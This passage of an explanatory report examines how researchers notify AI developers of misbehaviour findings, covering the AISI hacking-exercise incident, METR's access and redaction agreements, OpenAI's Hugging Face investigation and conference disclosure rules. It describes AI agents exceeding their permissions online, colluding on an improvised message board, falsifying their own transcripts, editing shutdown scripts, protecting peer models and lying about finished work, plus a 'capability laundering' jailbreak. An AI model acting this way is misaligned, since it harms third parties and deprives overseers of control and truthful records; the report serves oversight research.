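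Her answer rules out that explanation, but other doubts about realism remain. Some critics suggested that the models may have recognised a simulation, according to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, which draws on reporting by Axios. The team had also run its file-transfer tests in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model's files. The behaviour therefore does not depend on special laboratory software, but the scenario was still invented, so the model could still have recognised it as a test.

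Part of the dispute was about whether models have a genuine motive to protect each other. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, pointed out in reply that the team had never argued that models have one. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) calls "peer-preservation" a descriptive label that implies neither consciousness nor intent. The label still makes it sound as if the models intend to protect each other, and a developer who saw the draft might have objected to it. The team could have kept the term and put the qualification in the first paragraph.

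The code and data were public, so other researchers could do some of the checking a developer might have done. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The effect appeared again, and in most scenarios the tested models again gave more protection to a model with a good record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

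The replication also replaced the threatened AI model with a human employee who would lose their job, and the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the idea that they are loyal to other AIs in particular, though falsifying an assessment to protect an employee is still misbehaviour.

Nobody outside Google can fully explain the gap between the published and replicated results for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team reran the model with an unchanged set-up and also got figures different from the ones it had published. Google may have altered the model or the service that delivers it. The replication used a different service to reach the models. The amount of reasoning also matters, since more of it increased misbehaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. A reply from Google giving the model version and default settings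 on the relevant dates would be more useful than a general statement about its commitment to safety.

### The UK AI Security Institute's report

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents attempting a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unauthorised actions on the open internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

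AISI discovered the activity on 28 July and published its account on 4 August. Before publication, it told GitHub, where much of the activity had happened, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and warn affected users. OpenAI says it learned of the incident on 3 August (OpenAI, 2026), and it posted its own account the next day. It is unclear when AISI first told Anthropic.

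GitHub needed the information at once because people could still come across the agents' material. There was also a case for telling the two developers earlier than the day before publication. Other organisations were testing the same models, sometimes with safeguards turned off, and a developer could have warned them to check their internet access. On 29 July, another testing firm, Irregular, had told OpenAI about an incident of its own, in which OpenAI models attacked a real website that they mistook for part of a test.

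OpenAI's account describes the two actions in more detail. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. In the other, it exposed to the internet a server that held code for attacking the test network. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that anyone outside contacted it. OpenAI attributes these findings to AISI, so its page clarifies AISI's evidence but does not independently confirm it.

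GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, which by itself is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 15%. In that run, the agent partly relied on the token an earlier agent had left behind, and Mythos 5 agents also reused accounts from earlier runs. The 122 runs were therefore not independent trials, and although AISI does not present 10 in 122 as the models' normal rate of misconduct, a developer could reasonably object to anyone who did.

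OpenAI's main objection was that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", as a spokesperson told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). AISI had already acknowledged this. It had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access, and some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise the intended way. In other runs, though, the agents had everything they needed and still went outside the exercise, so the faulty prompts cannot explain all the behaviour.

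Outside experts drew different conclusions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the agents had done the hacking they were asked to do, and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, was more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers that have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Rerunning the agents in a sealed imitation of the internet, with and without an explicit ban on contacting outsiders, would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the ban stopped the behaviour, Mitchell's explanation would look much stronger.

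OpenAI had also reported related evidence in *GPT-5.6*, the system card describing the model family's pre-release tests. It describes a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the rates remained low. This doesn't confirm what happened at AISI, but it means readers should not assume from the phrase "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use" that the tendency appears only under those conditions.

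Anthropic, whose model accounted for most of the actions, said on X that it was working with AISI to get more details and investigate, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. This acknowledgement neither accepts nor disputes the findings, so a fair report would say that Anthropic was still investigating on the day of publication.

Country News also shows why researchers should publish a developer's reply in full rather than paraphrase it. It reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol used the internet in ways that the prompt forbade. But OpenAI wrote that the prompt named some systems as off limits and did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet. The paraphrase makes the model look more disobedient than OpenAI's text does, and leaves out a possible cause that AISI had itself identified.

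### Whether notice mainly helps the company

Some researchers give no notice because they expect the company to use the time for publicity. It can prepare a flattering statement, brief friendly journalists or announce the behaviour first as its own discovery. It can also use a frightening result to advertise how powerful its model is. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed hacking incidents shortly before AISI's report, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Their suspicion shows that readers do not always trust a company's candour, but it is not evidence that the disclosures were a stunt.

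AISI's case suggests that shorter notice does little to stop a developer from framing the findings in its own way. OpenAI published its account within a day of hearing from the institute and framed the incident as a problem with test environments, but a day was not enough time to rerun the exercise. A researcher who cuts the notice period from two weeks to one day would therefore lose most of the chance of a replication and still leave the company enough time to write a press statement.

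Being beaten to publication hurts researchers, particularly students who need credit for a new result. The public loses less, since it learns about the behaviour sooner, although perhaps in the company's preferred wording. None of the three recent cases provides evidence that a developer used advance notice to publish first. But three cases are too few to show that this is rare, and in two of them it is unclear whether the developers had any notice.

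An error can do researchers more harm. If the three researchers discover after publication that a faulty script produced half of their 14 edits, they can correct the paper, but many people will remember only the first headline. The developer can then cite the mistake whenever the same group reports something else. Even a correct result can be less convincing if it leaves an obvious question unanswered. Much of the discussion of Palisade's thread was about whether the instructions had conflicted, which a few more experiments could have addressed before Palisade posted it.

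Colleagues can catch many of these problems, as the commenters on Palisade's work did, so researchers should ask them before telling the company. Only the developer has certain other facts, but researchers can request some of these without revealing the finding. In an ordinary technical query, they could ask which model version a given name referred to between two dates, whether the service adds a system prompt and what the default reasoning setting was. They could then correct the method before sending the draft.

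The company could still use the notice period to prepare its publicity, but the researchers could use it to get their transcripts, answers to likely objections and a plain summary ready for the same morning.

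## Agreements that give the developer a say over publication

The three researchers tested a public model as ordinary customers, so they decide for themselves when to publish and what to print. They may lose some of that freedom if they accept more access than a customer gets. Suppose the developer reads their draft and offers to let them repeat the 200 tasks on its next, unreleased model, and to show them the model's raw reasoning and some internal documents about its training. A rival could learn from this material how the company trains its models, so the developer will probably want a signed contract before it shares anything, rather than just an email promising two weeks' notice.

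Such a contract is hard to draft because the finding is itself non-public. If the unreleased model edits the shutdown script in 30 of 200 runs, only the company and the research team know. A clause that protects "any non-public information" therefore covers that result as well as the training methods.

### Four powers in one contract

A contract for privileged access can give the developer four powers over publication. A single clause on "confidentiality" or "review" may grant several of them, so researchers should check for each.

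A duty to protect confidential facts applies to everything the researchers say, including in conversation. Under rules METR has published for its own staff, they refer to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. METR also warns them that confirming they don't have access to something can give information away, and requires them to base any comment about a developer on public information alone. Under a similar rule, if the three researchers read the raw reasoning and later criticised the released model, the developer could claim that they were drawing on what they saw in confidence. They can protect themselves by posting their original result before they sign, or at least by leaving a dated copy with someone else.

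If an agreement lets the developer redact a finished text, the damage depends on what it may remove and whether the researchers may tell readers that something is missing. Suppose the raw reasoning showed that the model understood the shutdown order in 24 of its 30 edits. If the developer removed that finding, readers would still see a rate of 15% but might assume that the model was confused. If the researchers could disclose that the developer had removed evidence about the model's reasoning, readers would at least know not to guess.

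A power to approve the text goes further, because it also covers the wording, the conclusions and facts that are already public. OpenAI had this power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

A company can end researchers' access without a contract clause by not inviting them back, even if the contract has generous publishing terms. The influence this gives the company is also the hardest to detect, because nobody can identify which sentence a researcher softened in the hope of another invitation.

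### One report on four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored its agents. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

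METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, it sent the companies a courtesy draft, explicitly as notice rather than a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement because it previously had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But the GPT-5.6 Sol post, which METR published about a month after the *Frontier Risk Report*, still needed OpenAI's approval.

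The four companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it concedes that this judgement was subjective. It also admits that the companies removed a number of interesting supporting details that it did not flag. METR states at the top of the report that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions, but this does not mean that the companies removed little.

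METR acknowledges that the prospect of future access influenced its work. It writes that it relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes dropped criticisms of a company if it could not firmly defend them and they mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

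A careful editor with no ties to the industry might also have cut weak and marginal claims, but METR had a reason to be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, and readers cannot check whether it was. The missing comparisons may be a greater loss for readers who want to know which company has the most work to do, since reward-hacking rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tracker.

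### Leaving without a trace

Any company could also leave the pilot silently before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR describes this approval as coming after the private reports, so a company could read what METR had found about it before deciding whether to appear in the public report. The public report covers four companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether any others started the pilot and left.

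This could distort the record. Suppose six companies let a tester run the shutdown tasks on their internal models, 200 times each, and the two with the worst results then leave.

| Company | Edited scripts in 200 runs | Rate | After reading its private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1% | Stays |
| B | 4 | 2% | Stays |
| C | 6 | 3% | Stays |
| D | 14 | 7% | Stays |
| E | 30 | 15% | Leaves |
| F | 40 | 20% | Leaves |

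Across all six companies, the models edited the script in 96 of 1,200 runs, or 8%. The published report covers only companies A to D, whose models did so in 26 of 800 runs, or 3.25%. The highest rate in the report is 7%, while an omitted model has a rate of 20%. Every number in the report is correct, and the tester has redacted nothing.

Withdrawals can mislead readers even more when a study is repeated. If all six companies stay in the first year but E and F leave in the second, the tester's published average falls from 8% to 3.25% even though no model has changed. Readers would probably conclude that the industry had improved. METR tentatively plans to repeat its own exercise in late 2026, and its two reports would be comparable only if the same companies took part.

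Exits do not always cause bias. If two companies left for a reason unrelated to their results, such as their lawyers being busy, the published average would be too high as often as too low. But readers need to know that companies left before they can ask why.

A company's silent exit also undermines reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. That would still be true of the agents METR described even if a company with more dangerous agents had left. But METR also concluded that the agents could not make such a deployment highly robust against efforts to stop it, and the missing company's agents could be an exception.

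The best argument for silent exit is that companies might otherwise refuse to join. If D, E and F in the example had refused to join a test they could not leave, the tester could have published only the results for A, B and C, which average 2%. Silent exit would have added D's results, and E and F would have received private reports that might lead them to fix their models. METR offered the option partly for the sake of its relationships with the companies, and a first attempt may not have been possible without it.

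A tester could keep the option and still reduce the harm by stating how many companies began. Readers who know that six started and four finished can work out that the true average is between 2.2%, if the missing models never edited the script, and 35.5%, if they always did. That range is too wide to be a very useful estimate, but it would stop anyone from quoting 3.25% as the industry's rate. However, there are so few leading AI companies that journalists might guess which ones had left.

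### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate under much more specific terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe the attack and the agreement in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

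OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. Within those dates, the agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
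3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they actively conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the hacking exercise they were attempting contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The first six closely resemble questions in a proposal that METR had published on 28 July, the day before the two sides reached agreement, according to METR's *Updates*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Since a full investigation might take weeks or months, METR suggested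 that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

The OpenAI investigation was of the narrower kind and left out three of the most important questions in METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These are the questions a customer or regulator would most want answered about a propensity. The seven remaining questions concern only what happened between 26 June and 13 July.

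#### The return visits

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more during the visit. The full record of the message board arrived late on the last day. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August, the researchers asked OpenAI for a broader set of data. They also offered to proceed without it, so long as they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to learn how it had selected the existing data.

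During that visit, the team tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could match only three of those to agents in its transcripts. It reported this limitation in its next draft. OpenAI then repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the team back on 15 and 16 August to see a much fuller set. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

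A report written after the planned two days would have missed one of the findings. On the third visit, the team learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed output from a command that had never run. The team found at least 96 cases, all of them small tests.

The right to describe gaps in the evidence seems to have helped the researchers get more of it. If OpenAI didn't release more transcripts, the independent researchers could report that most were missing. OpenAI may also have simply wanted a better report, and the researchers praise its staff for being forthcoming. But an agreement forbidding the researchers to discuss the limits of their data would have removed one reason for OpenAI to improve it.

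#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general outline. It could redact any other non-public information, which included most of what they had to report, since nearly all their evidence came from inside the company. But the researchers could still have described the terms, and a report containing little else would have embarrassed OpenAI.

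The researchers and OpenAI looked for wording they could both accept to mark what OpenAI had removed. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some of the marked redactions are substantial. OpenAI removed context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report, so the researchers paraphrased others.

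It is harder to dispute an interpretation of a model's behaviour when a report paraphrases the transcripts instead of publishing them. Google DeepMind could challenge Palisade's account of the shutdown tests because Palisade had published its transcripts. But readers who doubt what the Hugging Face agents intended often have only the investigators' summary of the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI had influence beyond its formal power to redact. The researchers sent it six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and in response to its comments they corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. OpenAI used their investigation in its own report on the incident, but did not show them that report before the two were published together on 26 August.

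#### The model nobody could question

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The researchers could read the model's output but could not run it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of rerun with changed instructions that settled much of the argument about Palisade's tests. The designers of the hacking exercise estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues explain how impossible tasks lead an agent to look for ways to cheat, but without the model they could not test how HPIM would have behaved if every task had been possible.

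The researchers also depended on OpenAI to analyse the evidence. Nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They warn that its summaries may therefore be too charitable.

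METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It could probably have paid for this itself, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Its dependence on future invitations is more serious, because it cannot buy another company's internal transcripts. The researchers stand by their substantive claims, but admit that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redactions.

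### Anthropic's changing terms

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a longer investigation, in which METR would examine four incidents where its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides have to agree to any extension.

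The agreement had already proved useful by the time Anthropic announced it. The company had disclosed three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. An outside investigation can therefore improve a developer's account before the investigators publish anything.

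Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it regretted relying so heavily on their stated beliefs. METR's findings would help outsiders judge which explanation is better.

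It is unclear whether METR has published those findings. They are not in its list of updates up to 5 November, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report. METR published two reports that day on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this work is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

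#### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of one review, published on 20 October, or to block it altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review. They made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

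That is reassuring about this review, but it is little evidence of how often developers use a veto. Blocked reviews never appear, so the public would see only reviews with a clean record whether developers vetoed none of them or half of them. An unused veto may also influence a review if the reviewers leave out whatever they expect the developer to reject.

#### Redactions that METR could disclose

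The terms were better for METR's two reports of 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

Anthropic used the right extensively in at least one of the reports. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster too. The redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic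 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

A developer can reasonably withhold a method for building powerful AI faster, much as it could withhold a working exploit. But the same redaction also protects Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose justified which cut. A finding that a model deceives its users does not reveal such a method, so McCandlish's argument would not justify redacting a deception rate.

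The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In March, METR (2026) had also said that several claims in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 were weak without more analysis, though it agreed with the report's overall conclusion. These disagreements are better evidence of independence than a statement that the developer removed nothing important.

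An outside reviewer can also check the developer's own redactions. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage work. It found that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified them on balance. The public still has to trust METR, but no longer has only the company's word to rely on.

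#### Employees' access without approval

On 15 October, Anthropic announced broader terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, but Anthropic may still make limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

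The power to redact only listed topics is much narrower than the power to remove "any non-public information". Under the new terms, the developer could not remove the rate at which its model edited shutdown scripts unless someone could show that the figure revealed the model's architecture. But the October and November reviews took place under earlier agreements, so they do not show how the new terms work in practice. It is also unclear whether the new terms apply to the investigation of the four incidents.

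### What the three researchers could ask for

The three researchers have much less bargaining power than METR. The developer can easily withdraw its offer, and they may not be able to pay a lawyer to negotiate. But they already have a result they can publish, so they can afford to refuse a bad contract. They might ask for these terms:

- The contract does not cover their original 14 edits in 200 runs, or anything they could repeat through ordinary access.
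- The developer may redact only subjects on an agreed list, and the rate of misbehaviour is not on it.
- They may describe the contract, mark each redaction and tell readers whether a conclusion depends on it.
- If the developer does not send its redactions within ten working days, they may publish the text as it stands.

The first term is the most important. Without it, researchers could give up their existing freedom to publish a paper in exchange for evidence they may never be allowed to publish. The developer has little reason to object, since the term allows researchers to disclose only what a customer could find out.

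The second term will probably be harder to win for an unreleased model. The developer could fairly reply that it may never release the version the researchers test, and that people would still associate a rate of 15% with the final model even if the company had fixed the behaviour. The researchers could agree to withhold the figure until release, or until an agreed date if the model hasn't been released by then. If the developer insists on approving the whole text, they could still accept access for a second paper, provided they publish the first before signing.

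## What conferences require of papers on model behaviour

The three researchers can turn down a developer's contract, but they must follow a conference's rules if they want it to publish their paper. Conferences publish much of the leading research in computer science. The large machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS.

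The security conferences became stricter partly because of a scandal. Without asking for consent, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system. IEEE S&P accepted the resulting paper in 2021, and the researchers later withdrew it. In 2022, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up committees to examine papers that raise ethical concerns. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues trace this history in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, using interviews with 20 security researchers and 99 calls for papers (conferences' invitations to submit work).

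### The rules at each venue

NeurIPS (2026) has a disclosure rule in its handbook's code of ethics. ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts its guidelines from that code. USENIX, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS set out their rules in their calls for papers. The NDSS entry in the table relies on a comparison of the four security conferences' 2024 calls by Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. The entry's information on who checks comes from Hantke and colleagues.

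| Venue and edition | What triggers a duty to notify | By when | What authors must write | Who checks, and the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | "exposing a security vulnerability in a system" | No date | The known or expected consequences of the research | Reviewers flag papers and ethics reviewers comment. The programme chairs can reject a paper or revoke its publication. |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing | No date | A discussion of risks directly tied to the work | Reviewers flag papers. The guidelines name no sanction. |
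| USENIX Security '27 | Nothing explicit | No date | Nothing on notice, though an ethics section is "strongly encouraged" | Reviewers assess ethics. The chairs and committee can reject. |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems" | "no later than the rebuttal deadline" | The steps the authors have taken or plan to take | Reviewers and an ethics committee. The chairs can reject. |
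| ACM CCS 2026 | "real-world vulnerability analysis" triggers an ethics section, with disclosure as one example of a precaution | No date | A section called "Ethical Considerations" | The chairs of each subject track. Rejection is possible. |
| NDSS 2024 | Vulnerabilities | No date reported | Guidance on affected parties and possible harms | An ethics committee advises. The chairs can reject. |

ICLR has its own code of ethics, which may differ from NeurIPS's, so authors who plan to submit there should read the current version.

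IEEE S&P is the only venue in the table with a known deadline for notifying vendors. It strongly recommends telling them before submitting the paper. Authors who cannot do so have until the rebuttal, when they answer reviewers' questions, and the chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases. Because IEEE S&P does not accept papers conditionally, reviewers may treat missing notice as a reason to reject. A rejected paper cannot be resubmitted until a year after its original submission.

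NeurIPS says authors should "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners", which lets the company being criticised set the terms. That works if the company has a sensible procedure, but several developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, and the weapons bounties require open-ended secrecy. An author who followed the rule literally could be bound by a procedure that forbids publishing the paper. NeurIPS is unlikely to intend that, and the word "should" gives authors some room to refuse.

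Enforcement at NeurIPS is also fairly light. In a call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as a second round, mainly for flagged papers, and says that the main reviews alone decide acceptance. However, the handbook allows the programme chairs to reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. A paper that exposed a vulnerability without notice would therefore probably draw a critical comment, which the authors could answer. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication, and its penalties include notifying the authors' universities.

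The ethics committees at the security conferences have no formal power to reject papers either. According to Hantke and colleagues, one or two members usually read a flagged paper, ask the authors questions and make a recommendation to the chairs. The chairs have sometimes published a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics.

Rules can change a lot from year to year. In 2024, USENIX Security's call for papers set out what it expected authors to do about vulnerabilities. In 2025, the conference made an ethics section compulsory, which surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle that year, mainly for lacking the section. For 2027, USENIX has made the section optional again and refers authors to its 2026 guidelines for examples. The ACM CCS 2026 paper template states that the conference follows USENIX's 2026 policy, which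 USENIX has since relaxed.

### Three papers under these rules

Suppose a paper presents a new jailbreak that gets a deployed model to explain how to make a nerve agent. IEEE S&P's wording is broad enough to cover it, so the authors would have to tell the developer by the rebuttal and describe their plans in the version they submit. At ACM CCS, they would need to include the ethics section. At NeurIPS, what they must do depends on whether reviewers consider a jailbreak a security vulnerability. If the developer excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, the authors could cite that to argue that it is not one.

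ICML has no rule that lets reviewers object when authors have not notified the developer. Reviewers can, however, flag a paper over legal compliance, which ICML says includes "terms of use", and testing a model for harmful output often breaks the developer's usage rules. A reviewer could therefore more easily question whether the authors had permission to run the test than whether they reported the result to the developer.

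Suppose a second paper finds that, in 4% of 1,000 conversations, a deployed model lies to users about having finished their work. Nobody attacked the model, and the authors know of no way to exploit the behaviour, so the rules on vulnerabilities do not clearly apply. NeurIPS's code has an entry on deception, but it concerns research that people could use to deceive others and does not mention models that deceive their own users.

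IEEE S&P comes closest to covering the deception paper, because it has a separate rule for experiments on live systems that other people own. The authors would have to discuss how they avoided disrupting the service or wasting its staff's time. But the rule concerns harm done by the experiment, so they could satisfy it without telling the developer what they found, by explaining that they sent 1,000 ordinary requests through a paid account.

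Authors could still argue that a model's lying is a vulnerability in a broad sense. CERT/CC's definition, for example, includes behaviour that violates an implicit security policy. But if they decide that it is a bad tendency rather than a vulnerability, they can choose whether to notify anyone. They would be wise to state their decision in a sentence, because a reviewer from the security field may otherwise assume that they forgot, even if a machine learning reviewer might never think of the question.

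The deception paper is also more likely to end up at a venue with weaker rules. Both IEEE S&P and USENIX Security may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to security or privacy. USENIX also requires machine learning work to be relevant to people who study the security of whole systems. A paper that measures how often a model lies might not meet that requirement, so it would probably go to NeurIPS or ICML.

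Suppose a third paper ranks six companies' models by how often they cheat on coding tasks. None of the rules quoted above requires its authors to show the companies their results or to give all six the same notice. If the test includes unpublished jailbreaks, the rules on vulnerabilities apply to those jailbreaks but not to the ranking, and the authors may have to tell all six developers about them.

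Financial disclosure requirements matter more for the ranking. Once a paper is accepted, NeurIPS makes its authors list outside support for the work from the previous 36 months, including computing services, and any financial ties that could seem to influence them. If one of the six companies had given the authors free use of its models, readers would want to know that before trusting that company's place in the ranking.

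USENIX Security requires authors to make their data and code public on acceptance wherever possible. This could be a problem for papers that test models, because developers can train their next models on published test questions. USENIX allows exceptions for licensing limits, "adversarial risk" and harm to the people studied. Authors who want to withhold their questions would have to persuade the committee that keeping them out of future training is a comparable reason.

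### What a disclosure statement contains

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, provides a useful example of a disclosure statement. The paper describes "capability laundering", in which a weaker model without safeguards splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, sends them to a stronger model and combines the answers. The stronger model never receives the whole task, so filters that check each request separately may miss it.

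The team states in an appendix that, before publication, it disclosed the attack and its findings to "the affected model providers and other impacted parties". The reports described what an attacker would need, gave representative examples and explained why existing safeguards might fail. The team offered to help the recipients reproduce the findings and invited them to discuss remedies.

After publication, Russinovich and colleagues still welcome joint analysis of cases in which the defences fail, tests of proposed defences and questions about their method. This is sensible for a problem with no quick patch. It would also suit a propensity finding, because a developer that needs three months to study why its model lies could still contribute after the paper is out.

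The statement is less informative about what happened next. It names no recipients, dates or replies, so readers cannot tell how long the developers had or whether any of them disputed the findings. For the shutdown paper, the three researchers could provide this information in four or five sentences, saying when and where they sent the notice, which files they included, whether the developer replied and what it said, and whether it had any right to approve the text.

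Russinovich and colleagues also say they will not publish the code that automates the attack, but will give it to qualified researchers who ask for it. Including this information makes a statement about notice more useful, because readers can see which details the authors thought too dangerous to publish and how others could still check the work.

### How often papers mention disclosure

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found that 257 papers, or 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, while 839 had no discussion of ethics. Most of those 839 were theoretical, or proposed designs or methods for finding vulnerabilities, so their authors usually had no particular vulnerability to report and did not necessarily break a rule by leaving out disclosure.

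The study does not separate papers about AI from the rest, so it cannot show how many authors who found a jailbreak told the developer, let alone how many who measured deception did. It also counts any mention of disclosure, so a paper with one vague sentence counts as much as one that gives dates and replies.

Hantke and colleagues searched the 2024 papers for words related to ethics and found them in 28.3% of papers at USENIX Security, 23.0% at IEEE S&P, 20.7% at NDSS and 16.5% at ACM CCS. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, ACM CCS also gave authors the least guidance that year. Clear guidance may therefore encourage authors to write about ethics, although the conferences may also attract different kinds of research.

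### Notice and anonymous review

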